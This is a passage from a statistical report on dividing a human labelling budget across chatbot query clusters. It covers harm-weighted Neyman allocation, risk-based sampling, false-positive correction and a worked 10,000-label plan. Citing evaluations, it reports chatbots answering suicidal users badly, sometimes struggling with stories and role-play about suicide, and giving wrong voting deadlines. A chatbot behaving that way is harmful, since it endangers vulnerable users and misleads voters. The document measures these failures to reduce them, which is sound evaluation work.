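To measure total harm, the developer estimates Σ wₖhₖeₖ. The variance of this estimate is Σ wₖ²hₖ²σₖ² / nₖ, and by the same reasoning as in Neyman allocation, it is smallest for a given number of labels when nₖ is proportional to wₖhₖσₖ. In the example, the estimate of 303 then has a margin of error of 17, compared with 136 under proportional allocation. Proportional allocation has 64 times the variance, so it would need 640,000 labels to be as precise.

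Even the figure of 136 understates the problem with proportional allocation. Cluster E gets only five labels, and there is a 59% chance that all five answers are fine, in which case the estimate leaves out the cluster's 50 units of harm. If one of the five is bad, the estimate for the cluster is 100.

Concentrating labels on the clusters where errors do the most harm makes other estimates less precise. The plain error rate is 6.6%, and its margin of error grows from 0.45 to 0.72 percentage points because the clusters for writing help and common facts lose most of their labels.

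The formula also assumes that all failures in a cluster are equally bad. Suppose instead that nine out of ten failures in cluster E do no harm and the tenth has a weight of 10,000. The average weight is still 1,000, but the harm is much harder to measure, and the best number of labels for the cluster rises from 1,733 to about 4,100. Annotators should therefore record how bad an answer is, as well as whether it is bad.

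For training, the developer minimises the harm that remains after the model has been trained on the labels. Adding harm weights to the earlier training rule makes nₖ proportional to (wₖhₖaₖ)^(1/(1+b)). The table uses b = 0.05 and the same aₖ for every cluster. Writing and suicide get equal numbers of labels because suicide has a thousandth of the traffic but a thousand times the harm, so wₖhₖ is the same for both. If labels can remove the same fraction of the mistakes in every cluster, aₖ is proportional to eₖ, and the training rule gives results within about 150 labels of the expected-harm column.

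Training benefits much less than measurement. With such flat curves, the division in the table lowers the harm that labels can remove by about 8% compared with proportional allocation. That harm falls by a quarter in cluster E, although the curve is unreliable at a starting point as low as five labels. It rises by 6% in writing help.

### A ranking is not enough

Most people would agree that a bad answer to a suicidal user is worse than a bad answer about a medicine, which is worse than a clumsy email. But the developer can't use this ranking alone to decide how many labels to buy. Health has a weight of 20, so any higher weight for cluster E would fit the ranking, whether it is 21, which would give the cluster 41 labels, or 10,000.

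| Harm weight of E | Labels for E (expected harm) | Total harm per 1,000 messages | Variance under proportional allocation, compared with the best division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 194 | 258 | 6.4 times |
| 1,000 | 1,650 | 303 | 64 times |
| 10,000 | 6,640 | 753 | 917 times |

People find it hard to compare a clumsy email directly with a failure in a suicidal crisis. A developer could instead ask for easier comparisons and multiply the answers. If a failure on suicide is 50 times as bad as one on health, a failure on health is 10 times as bad as one on obscure facts, and a failure on obscure facts is twice as bad as a clumsy email, then a failure on suicide gets 1,000 times the weight of a clumsy email. But the errors also multiply. If each ratio could be off by a factor of two, the weight could be anywhere from 125 to 8,000, and cluster E could get from about 240 to about 6,130 labels.

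A tenfold error in the weight matters less for the allocation than this range suggests. Suppose the developer wants to measure total harm and divides the labels using a weight of 100 when the right weight is 1,000. Reaching the same precision then takes 2.2 times as many labels as the best division, which is still far fewer than 64 times as many. Using 1,000 when the right weight is 100 takes only 16% more labels than the best division. If both values seem plausible, the higher one is safer.

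The weights matter more when the developer uses the results to choose between models. For example, a new version might cut the error rate on suicide and self-harm from 10% to 5% but raise the error rate on common facts from 4% to 6%. If suicide and self-harm errors have a weight of 1,000, total harm falls by 19 units per 1,000 messages, but with a weight of 100 it rises by 3.5. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues scored ten models on 809 measures of helpful and harmful behaviour, and the models' ranking changed with the choice of weights.

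### Who decides how bad a failure is?

A developer that sets the weights alone has an interest in the result, and its engineers may know little about suicide or medicine. A broader panel of ten people decided what to measure in *K-Bench* (2026), a test of how chatbots handle mental health conversations. The panel included clinicians, researchers, two AI developers and people who had been patients, some of whom had also used AI for support. They chose to test whether a chatbot could keep up a competent conversation as well as whether it could detect a crisis.

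OpenAI used clinicians to set the point values in a benchmark it released in September 2026. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes the work of more than 80 licensed experts. For each of 1,215 synthetic conversations, two specialists separately wrote criteria for a good answer and a third reviewed them, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*. The specialists gave each behaviour between −10 and +10 points for its clinical importance. OpenAI also consulted 44 people who had used AI for emotional support, but only about non-acute conversations.

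These points can't serve as harm weights without more work. They compare behaviours within a conversation, such as failing to ask about immediate danger and sounding cold, while hₖ compares whole clusters. The worst whole-number penalty is also at most ten times the mildest, so the scale can't represent a thousandfold difference.

Clinicians may also disagree about severity even when they use the same scale. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 answers from four LLMs to invented messages about mental health, after practising together for 90 minutes. For the severity of potential harm, the reliability of one psychiatrist's rating was only 0.186, where 1 is perfect. This means that roughly 19% of the variation in the ratings came from differences between the answers, and the rest came from the raters.

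Averaging the three raised the reliability to 0.406. By the same formula, reaching 0.60, a level researchers usually call good, would take about seven psychiatrists per answer. The 1,650 labels for cluster E would then cover only about 236 answers.

Adding more raters wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because the psychiatrists judged answers by different standards. One mainly considered whether an answer could hurt someone, another whether it would encourage the person to seek help, and the third whether it suited the person's culture and circumstances. The third also wanted the chatbot to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional, and gave 92% of the answers 2 out of 5 on the scale for such boundaries. When the first psychiatrist gave a 4, the third nearly always gave a 2. The average, 3, matches neither view, and a larger panel's average would depend on how many members held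 each view.

The disagreement was greatest for answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and smallest for answers about attention deficit disorder. Weighting by harm therefore puts many of the labels where they are least consistent. The researchers advise modeling each clinical approach separately and treating disagreement as a warning sign (Stanford University, 2026).

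In the same study, the psychiatrists hardly separated how severe a harm would be from how likely it was, and their ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.91. This is a problem for the expected-harm formula, which multiplies a failure rate by the average harm of a failure. If the people who set hₖ have already allowed for how often failures happen, the formula counts frequency twice.

### Protecting the worst-served cluster

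Adding up harms implies that enough clumsy emails are as bad as a failure in a suicidal crisis. Someone who rejects this could instead try to serve the worst-served cluster as well as possible. Jafari and colleagues regard averaging experts' ratings as a policy choice because it affects who bears the clinical risk. Adding up harms is a similar choice because it allows harms to some users to outweigh harms to others.

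The difficulty is deciding what "worst" means. If it means the highest error rate, the worst-served cluster in the example is obscure facts, at 30%. All the training labels would go there until the rate fell to 10%, and only then could any go to suicide or health. If it means the most harm per message, hₖeₖ, the worst is suicide and self-harm (cluster E), at 100 compared with 2 for health. All the labels would then go to cluster E until its error rate fell from 10% to 0.2%. If training couldn't achieve that, the cluster would use up the whole budget.

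Neither version weights clusters by traffic, so a topic raised once in a million messages counts as much as writing help. Favouring the worst groups can also raise the average error, as Tae and Whang found with Slice Tuner.

A more practical approach is to set a maximum acceptable failure rate for each dangerous cluster, which doesn't require anyone to compare the harm of a bad answer about suicide with that of a bad answer about emails. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of answers in a cluster are bad, annotators must check about 300 answers and find no failures. For a limit of 0.1%, they must check about 3,000. The developer can therefore see roughly how many labels a strict limit requires before committing to it, although a single failure would mean that more were needed.

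### How OpenAI tests rare conversations

The best public figures on dangerous chatbot conversations come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). It estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that, in a given week, 0.15% of users have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

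Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers for this work. OpenAI concentrated on difficult conversations rather than sampling at random. The clinicians' comparisons covered 630 cases on suicide and self-harm, 677 on psychosis, mania and similar conditions, and 507 on emotional dependence on the chatbot. This division is closer to equal than proportional, since signs of suicidal thinking appear in five times as many messages as signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample of 1,800 messages would contain only about one with signs of suicidal thinking, and finding 630 that way would require labeling about 1.26 million messages.

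The clinicians judged that GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o. They agreed with one another on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which is modest because people tossing coins would agree half the time.

OpenAI also ran automatic tests on more than 1,000 hard conversations about suicide and self-harm. The new version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of them and the previous version in 77%. The company chose cases likely to provoke bad answers and warns that the error rates don't describe average traffic. A developer who used the new version's 9% error rate as eₖ in the expected-harm formula would probably overstate the harm. Weighting can't correct the estimate, because nobody knows how likely each real message was to end up in the test.

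Hard tests may not show how much answers have improved in real traffic, either. On a hard test of conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, the share of undesired answers fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%. In challenging conversations from real traffic, OpenAI estimated a drop of 65%. Hard cases help compare versions and find new kinds of failure, but measuring harm requires a sample in which each conversation's chance of selection is known.

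OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, and the company's longer update in May give no new traffic shares. In August, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still used the 0.15% figure, which comes to 1.35 million people a week if ChatGPT has 900 million users.

OpenAI's May update, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), shows a limitation of sorting by message. A request can look ordinary until one reads what the user wrote earlier, sometimes in another conversation. After OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use this context, safe responses rose by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. Annotators need the same context, so they may have to read a whole conversation to label one message in cluster E.

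Some dangerous requests may also be in other clusters. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 chatbot versions. In August 2026 it reported that newer models respond much better to obvious crises but sometimes still struggle with stories and role-play about suicide. A system that sorts by task might put those requests under writing help, where the harm weight is 1, so the developer should look for risk in every cluster.

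The error rate in cluster E may be falling quickly. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policy in about 99% of responses, compared with 86% for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. If cluster E's error rate fell from 10% to 1%, expected-harm allocation would cut its labels from 1,650 to 194, the same number it would get if its harm weight had fallen to 100 instead. A sample that small would have a 14% chance of containing no failures. The rule for measuring total harm would keep about 650 labels there, because the standard deviation falls more slowly than the error rate.

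General health tests may contain too few dangerous cases to show such changes. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) examined HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 health conversations, and found 332 about mental health. Of these, about 89 (26.8%) concerned postpartum depression, about 15 (4.5%) a suicidal crisis and about 3 (0.9%) psychosis.

### Sampling by risk

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for finding rare, harmful content while still measuring how common it is. Pinterest, an image-sharing website, has run the system daily for over a year to estimate what share of all views go to content that breaks a rule. This is content moderation rather than chatbot evaluation, and an LLM does most of the labelling, but the sampling method would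 also work with human annotators.

1. A safety model gives each item a risk score. New items that have no score yet get a typical one, such as the day's median.

2. The system multiplies the item's views by its risk score plus a small floor. The result is the item's selection weight. Without the floor, an item with a score of zero could never enter the sample.

3. It draws items at random, with chances proportional to their weights, and an LLM checks whether each one breaks the rule.

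4. It corrects for the uneven chances with inverse-probability weighting, so the extra attention to risky items doesn't raise the estimate.

The risk score only affects which items the LLM checks, so a high-scoring item that turns out to be harmless still counts as harmless. Weighting by views is much like weighting by harm, since a bad image does more damage if more people see it. A chatbot developer could instead multiply each message's risk score by the harm a bad answer would do.

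Suppose 500 of a million messages show signs of suicidal thinking. A classifier gives a risk score of 0.9 to 450 of them and, by mistake, to 1% of the messages without such signs. All other messages score zero, and the floor is 0.01. A sample of 1,800 drawn using these scores would contain about 38 messages with signs of suicidal thinking, compared with about one in a random sample of the same size. Each high-risk label would represent about 12 messages, and each low-risk label about 1,080.

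The estimate is right on average, but the 50 messages that the classifier missed cause over 90% of its remaining variance. About 95% of samples include none of them, and the developer then estimates a total of around 450. The other samples usually include one, and the estimate jumps to about 1,500. The sample is still as informative about the total as a random one nearly five times its size. A higher floor would make the jumps smaller but would use more labels on ordinary messages.

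Unequal weights also make the sample less useful for other questions. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

(Σ aᵢ)² / Σ aᵢ²

where aᵢ is the number of messages that label i represents. If all the labels represent the same number, the effective sample size is the actual one. In the example it is about 940, so for a general question unrelated to risk, the 1,800 labels are worth roughly as much as 940 random ones.

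Dobi and colleagues tested how strongly the risk score should affect selection, using 300,000 simulated items of which about 0.5% broke the rule. With 10,000 labels, multiplying views by the risk score made the margin of error 46% narrower than using views alone, an improvement that would otherwise take about 3.4 times as many labels. Squaring the score narrowed the margin by about another 15%. Raising the score to the fourth power found the most violations, at a fifth of the sampled items, but gave the widest margin, 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. The effective sample size had fallen to about 1% of the actual one because a few items with huge weights determined the result.

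An out-of-date risk model does less damage. In the same simulation, a severe loss of accuracy in the scores widened the margin by 63% but introduced almost no bias. On Pinterest itself, using the scores raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 in three policy areas. Pinterest keeps the actual rates of harmful content confidential.

### When most of the detected cases are false

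Weighting corrects for uneven selection but not for wrong labels, which can badly distort the estimate for a rare problem. Suppose 0.1% of content breaks a rule, and the labeller finds every violation but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the acceptable content. Among a million items, the labeller flags 1,000 violations and 999 acceptable items. Although 99.9% of the labels are right, about half of the flagged items are acceptable, so the measured rate is about twice the true one. Missing a tenth of the violations would matter much less, because it would lower the count by only 100.

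The same false-positive rate would make ten in eleven detected cases false at a share of 0.01%, which is OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania. OpenAI acknowledges the problem, compares it to a medical test for a rare disease, and warns that small changes in measurement can greatly change its figures.

False positives also distort the division of labels. At this rate, as in the earlier example of a small cluster, two thirds of the messages in cluster E would be unrelated. Out of a million messages, the chatbot would fail on 50 of the 500 real cases and, at its average error rate, on 66 of the 1,000 or so others. If the developer gives all 116 failures a weight of 1,000, the cluster's expected harm more than doubles. Its allocation rises from 1,650 labels to about 3,140, but only about 1,050 of those go to messages about suicide, so the developer learns less about how the chatbot handles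 them.

A vague definition can do the same. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM to classify 620,699 ChatGPT conversations. It found that 0.21% were about mental health when counting only real people explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, and 4.90% when counting any conversation that touched on the subject. A developer who widens a cluster like this must lower its harm weight, because the average failure in it is now less serious.

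Their classifier recognised 87% of mental health conversations and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. In a test sample, two thirds of its flags were correct, but these figures imply that about a tenth of the sample concerned mental health. If a topic made up only 0.05% of traffic, fewer than one in a hundred flags would be correct at the same error rates. A developer therefore can't assume that a classifier that worked on a broader subject will also work on suicidal messages.

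If the developer knows how often the labeller errs, a standard formula corrects the measured share:

true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

Here f is the false-positive rate and r is the fraction of real cases that the labeller finds. With f at 0.1% and r at 90%, a measured share of 0.19% is corrected to 0.1%. But f is hard to measure when it is so small. If people check 10,000 harmless messages and find that the labeller wrongly flagged ten, f could plausibly be from about 0.05% to 0.18%. At the upper end, the corrected share would be close to zero.

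Dobi and colleagues therefore base the size of their human checks on the number of harmless items they need. They also treat sudden rises in harmful content as suspect, since false positives tend to push the estimate up. After such a rise, the system relabels the same sample, and specialists check the cases that affect the estimate most. A chatbot developer would likewise have to pay people to read thousands of harmless messages to find out how common the dangerous ones are.

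## How can several rules be combined in one labelling plan?

A developer can combine the rules by giving each its own part of the budget. A random sample of all traffic measures quality, a minimum for every cluster ensures that none goes unchecked, and the remaining labels go where they should prevent the most harm. In the running example, this plan puts about half of the 10,000 labels on health. It sets aside 2,700 labels for measurement, and these estimate total harm more precisely than 10,000 labels divided in proportion to traffic would. The developer has to keep updating the plan, because traffic and error rates can change within weeks.

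### The rules side by side

| Aim | Rule | A. Writing | B. Common facts | C. Obscure facts | D. Health | E. Suicide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate, clusters' error rates unknown | Proportional | 5,000 | 3,000 | 1,200 | 795 | 5 |
| Overall error rate, clusters' error rates known | Neyman | 3,369 | 2,829 | 2,647 | 1,148 | 7 |
| Overall error rate and a check on every cluster | Minimum of 300 | 4,852 | 2,911 | 1,165 | 772 | 300 |
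| More weight for rare clusters | Square-root | 3,711 | 2,874 | 1,818 | 1,480 | 117 |
| Comparing clusters | Equal | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Fewest errors after training | Training rule (b = 0.05) | 4,886 | 3,004 | 1,255 | 848 | 7 |
| Collecting mistakes | Error-proportional | 1,515 | 1,818 | 5,455 | 1,205 | 8 |
| Labelling where most harm occurs | Expected harm | 330 | 396 | 2,376 | 5,248 | 1,650 |
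| Measuring total harm | Neyman with harm weights | 808 | 679 | 1,270 | 5,510 | 1,733 |
| Least harm after training | Training rule with harm weights | 1,634 | 1,004 | 812 | 4,916 | 1,634 |

The number of labels for suicide and self-harm changes most in relative terms, from 5 to 2,000 depending on the rule. Writing, obscure facts and health each vary by about 4,700 labels. Writing gets the most labels when every message counts equally, and obscure facts gets the most when every mistake counts equally. When mistakes are weighted by the harm they do, health gets about half the budget.

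Labels that train a model can't also test it, so averaging the rows wouldn't settle these conflicts. It is simpler to use separate labels for measurement and training.

### A plan for 10,000 labels

Suppose the developer wants to track the overall error rate, watch every cluster and train the next version to do less harm.

1. Reserve 2,000 labels for a random sample of all traffic, divided among the clusters in proportion to their size. Collect half of them at the start and spread the rest over the later batches.

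2. Top up every cluster to 300 labels at the start. The first half of the random sample already supplies that many for writing and common facts, so the other three clusters need 700 more. Keep these labels out of training too.

3. Use the first 1,700 labels as a pilot. They should contain about 172 mistakes, enough for rough estimates of each cluster's error rate, how much the harm varies and what a label costs. Asking the model about the same facts in other words helps to show which mistakes training could remove.

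4. Divide the other 7,300 labels by expected benefit. With flat learning curves, that means roughly in proportion to the harm that labels can remove. Suppose again that labels could remove half the mistakes in most clusters but only a tenth of those on obscure facts. The removable harm per 1,000 messages is then 5 units for A, 6 for B, 7.2 for C, 79.5 for D and 25 for E.

5. Record every label's chance of selection, its date and the version of the model.

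6. Spend the 7,300 labels in batches, and recompute the division after each one.

If the pilot estimates hold up, the final numbers are:

| Cluster | Random sample | Top-up | Targeted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Writing help | 1,000 | 0 | 298 | 1,298 |
| B. Common facts | 600 | 0 | 357 | 957 |
| C. Obscure facts | 240 | 180 | 428 | 848 |
| D. Health and medication | 159 | 221 | 4,730 | 5,110 |
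| E. Suicide and self-harm | 1 | 299 | 1,487 | 1,787 |
| Total | 2,000 | 700 | 7,300 | 10,000 |

With the 2,700 measurement labels, the developer can estimate the overall error rate of 6.6% to within 0.9 percentage points, and total harm of 303 units per 1,000 messages to within 52 units. With 10,000 proportional labels, the estimate of total harm would be within 136 units. The developer sets the numbers of measurement labels before seeing any results, which avoids the bias that comes from reusing a pilot whose results guided later sampling.

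*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes similar safeguards in its allocation rule. It sets a minimum number of labels for each stratum and a floor on the estimated variance, so a stratum still gets labels if the pilot happens to find no mistakes in it.

Anyone who reuses the labels needs the record of selection chances. If the period covers 10 million messages, each measurement label on writing represents 5,000 messages and each one on suicide represents about 17. A plain average would give suicide a weight of 11%, although it makes up only 0.05% of traffic.

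The plan also needs enough traffic. It requires 1,787 messages on suicide and self-harm. Ten million messages include 5,000 on this topic, but one million include only 500. A smaller company would have to collect messages for longer or move the unused labels to health.

Label prices could disrupt the plan more than traffic does. If labels on health and suicide cost nine times as much as the others, the measurement part alone would cost as much as 8,140 ordinary labels, out of a budget that buys 10,000. Lowering the minimum to 100 would cut this to 4,360, but the margin of error on suicide would grow from 3.4 to 5.9 percentage points. The developer should therefore find out what expert labels cost before choosing the minimum.

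The allocation also depends on the harm weights. Lowering the health cluster's weight from 20 to 10 would take about 1,230 labels away from it, and more than half of those would go to the suicide cluster.

### Why keep the random sample?

Targeting depends on estimates that may be wrong or out of date. If an update to the chatbot raised the error rate on writing from 2% to 6%, it would add 20,000 bad answers per million messages, more than twice as many as health and suicide produce together. The targeted part gives writing only 298 labels because its error rate seemed low. The second half of the random sample supplies another 500, which would contain about 30 mistakes instead of the expected 10.

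Without a random sample or a minimum, the targeting rule might have ended all labelling of writing queries, and the problem could have gone unnoticed indefinitely.

The random sample also provides a check on the signals used for targeting, such as an automatic judge's scores or users' complaints. Comparing these signals with human labels on a sample of all traffic shows how many mistakes each one misses.

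Spending part of the budget on a random sample limits the damage if the developer later pools all the labels. If a fifth of the labels come from a random sample, every message has at least a fifth of the chance of being labelled that it would have if all the labels did, so no label can count for more than five times its normal weight.

Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, give a way to choose how much randomness to mix in. In the simplest version, each item's chance of selection is

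(1 − ρ) × targeted chance + ρ × uniform chance

where ρ is between 0 and 1. The method picks the ρ that gives the lowest variance in the worst case, assuming that its estimates of the model's errors could be off by a set amount. Li and colleagues tested this on a survey by trying to estimate a presidential candidate's approval rate from a limited number of answers. They trained the predictor on little data, so it was a poor judge of its own uncertainty. Purely targeted sampling was less precise than uniform sampling, and the mixture was more precise than both.

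But a well-stratified random sample is a harder baseline to beat. When Liu and colleagues adapted the method to their 19 question-answering systems, it beat uniform sampling with the same pilot for 18 of them, but proportional sampling within ten strata for only four. This is a good reason to keep the measurement part of the plan simple.

### Learning where labels are needed while spending them

*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) studied how to find out where human labels are needed without paying for a separate pilot. It used 68 survey questions that more than 2,000 Americans had answered, along with GPT-4o's predictions of each person's answers from a profile. The aim was to use the predictions to estimate the average human answer to each question with fewer people. The predictions didn't help at all for 38% of the questions.

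Their rule starts with a few labels for every question. It then gives the next label to the question with the highest value of

wₖ · Aₖ / (cₖ · nₖ²)

Here wₖ is the question's importance, cₖ is the price of a label and nₖ is the number of labels so far. Aₖ is the variance that remains after the correction for GPT-4o's predictions. Suppose two equally important questions have ten labels each, and Aₖ is 4 for one and 1 for the other. The next label would lower the variance by about 0.04 on the first or 0.01 on the second, so it goes to the first. Because Aₖ is unknown, the rule uses a high but plausible estimate, so a question that looks easy after a few labels still gets more. The estimate falls as labels accumulate.

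The table shows how much each rule's expected squared error exceeded that of the best possible division of 1,000 labels. The last two columns show the results when Ye and colleagues made the questions equally hard or doubled the spread in their difficulty on a logarithmic scale.

| Rule | Real difficulties | Equally hard | Spread doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues' rule | 3.9% | 1.9% | 11.7% |
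| Highest current estimate, with some random choices | 6.2% | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Equal numbers | 10.6% | 0% | 40.3% |
| Pilot, then a fixed division | 19.7% | 17.7% | 25.8% |

Always choosing the question with the highest current estimate was far worse, at 127.6%. The pilot did badly because it provided only about six labels per question. The plan above has at least 300 labels per cluster, so its pilot should be much more reliable.

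Equal division works well when the questions are similar in difficulty. With a quarter of the real spread in difficulty, its error was 0.8% above the best possible, compared with 2.0% for the adaptive rule. At half the real spread, the adaptive rule was slightly ahead. Its advantage was much larger when some questions mattered more than others. When importance ranged from zero to twice the average, equal division's error rose to 27.9% above the best possible, while the adaptive rule's stayed near 4%.

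Clusters of chatbot queries differ far more than that in importance. In the running example, proportional allocation has 1.24 times the lowest possible variance for the overall error rate, but 64 times the lowest possible for total harm. A developer who cares only about the overall rate may not need an adaptive rule, and one who cares about harm gets most of the benefit from using the harm weights, which no adaptive rule can learn from the labels.

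When the formula is used to estimate a chatbot's overall error rate, wₖ is the square of the traffic share. For total harm, wₖ is the square of the traffic share times the harm weight. Ye and colleagues recommend at least about ten groups with ten labels each, and note that a company can recompute the division between batches instead of after every label. Their rule assumes that each question's difficulty stays the same, which is unlikely for a chatbot whose developer keeps updating it.

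### When traffic and error rates change

If only the traffic shares change, old labels are still useful. Suppose health's share of messages doubles to 15.9%, writing's share falls by the same amount, and the error rate in each cluster stays the same. Putting the new shares into the weighted average raises the overall error rate from 6.6% to 7.2%. This update needs no new labels, and the developer only has to sort the traffic into clusters again.

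A category's share of conversations can change quickly. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) sorted 37,845 WildChat conversations from April 2023 to July 2025. Writing made up 53.7% of conversations in November 2023. Self-expression, which includes small talk, personal reflection and role-play, was generally below 10% until late 2024. It reached 13.7% in December 2024, 34.0% in January 2025 and 60.1% in June 2025.

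Australians in general probably didn't change their habits that much. WildChat contains conversations that people agreed to share in exchange for free use of a service, and the Australian part averages only about 1,350 a month, so a few heavy users could have a large effect. But a company's own logs can change just as abruptly when it gains a large customer or launches a new product.

Some changes in what people ask follow the calendar. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), personal use rises from about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and fell sharply on 16 April. A random sample should therefore cover whole weeks, and a developer who wants to test tax answers should schedule that labelling for early April.

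Elections can change a cluster's traffic, error rate and harm weight at once. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* reports that about half a percent of US conversations in April and May 2026 were about politics. The share rose by about 20% in states with May primaries, and a rough projection for November was 0.7%. At that share, a random sample of 2,000 messages would contain about 14 on politics, and fewer on how to vote. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) found that 8% of US adults were using chatbots for election information, and that 40% of these users asked chatbots about registration, polling places or voting by mail.

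Their answers were often unreliable. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. The rate was about one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT, so a developer can't borrow another company's figure. (Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive in part of the test, but the nonprofit got comparable results through the ordinary website.)

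The error rate also depends on what annotators count as an error. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box US elections* (2026) found problems in 29% of responses to general questions in English, but more than half of these were incomplete or unclear rather than wrong or outdated. CyberScoop describes follow-up tests in three states where two models' error rates had fallen to zero. Yet ChatGPT's lists of candidates in primaries for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time.

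Labels collected before an election may be a poor guide to the chatbot's behaviour afterwards. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) describes an experiment with ChatGPT users in five states. Before the election, 78% of answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, the voting-information source that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, but about a week after the election none did. The researchers had changed some questions to the past tense, which may explain part of the drop.

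A wrong voter registration deadline does harm only while people can still register, and the random sample may reveal the problem too late. The developer should therefore give voting queries their own cluster and a minimum number of labels several weeks before the first deadlines, then reassign those labels to other clusters when the polls close.

### How precise must the division be?

Small departures from the best division add little variance to the estimated overall error rate. Suppose clusters that should together get half the budget receive 20% too many labels, and the others receive 20% too few. The variance then rises by only about 4%. If the departures are 50%, it rises by a third.

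The best evidence on training concerns a different choice: how to divide a budget between demonstrations (written answers for the model to imitate) and preferences between answers. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested five splits, from all demonstrations to none, on mathematics, following instructions, summarising and helpfulness. On most tasks, 55% to 75% of the range of possible splits achieved at least 90% of the best score.

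The range found with a small model usually worked for a larger one too. Choosing the middle of the small model's range kept the larger model within 5% of its best score in 94.3% of cases. A chatbot developer could likewise try several ways of dividing the annotation budget among clusters on a small model first.

But even when a wide range of splits score well, some of them may waste many labels. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025), an earlier study of the same four skills, found that on three of them, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 with 75%. Flat learning curves can explain both this result and the wide range of good splits. When b is 0.05, discarding three quarters of the labels raises the removable error by only about 7%, so a very wasteful split can still score within 10% of the best.

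These studies suggest, but don't prove, that the division among clusters needn't be exact. Demonstrations and preferences can partly replace each other because they teach the same skill, but labels on writing may do nothing for answers about suicide. Wang and colleagues also trained and tested each model on one task at a time, using models of at most 14 billion parameters and mostly no more than 15,000 examples. A chatbot has to handle many tasks at once, including some that its training labels don't cover.

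Extreme splits of the budget are riskier than moderate ones. Raghavendra and colleagues found that models trained on preferences alone did poorly at mathematics, and that first spending less than a tenth of the budget on demonstrations raised scores by 15% to 20%. In Rolf and colleagues' image tests, average error also rose sharply near the extremes.

A very small cluster hardly affects the average, so a developer who accepted any division within 10% of the best average could give the suicide and self-harm cluster no labels. That cluster needs its own minimum number of labels, however wide the range of good divisions is.
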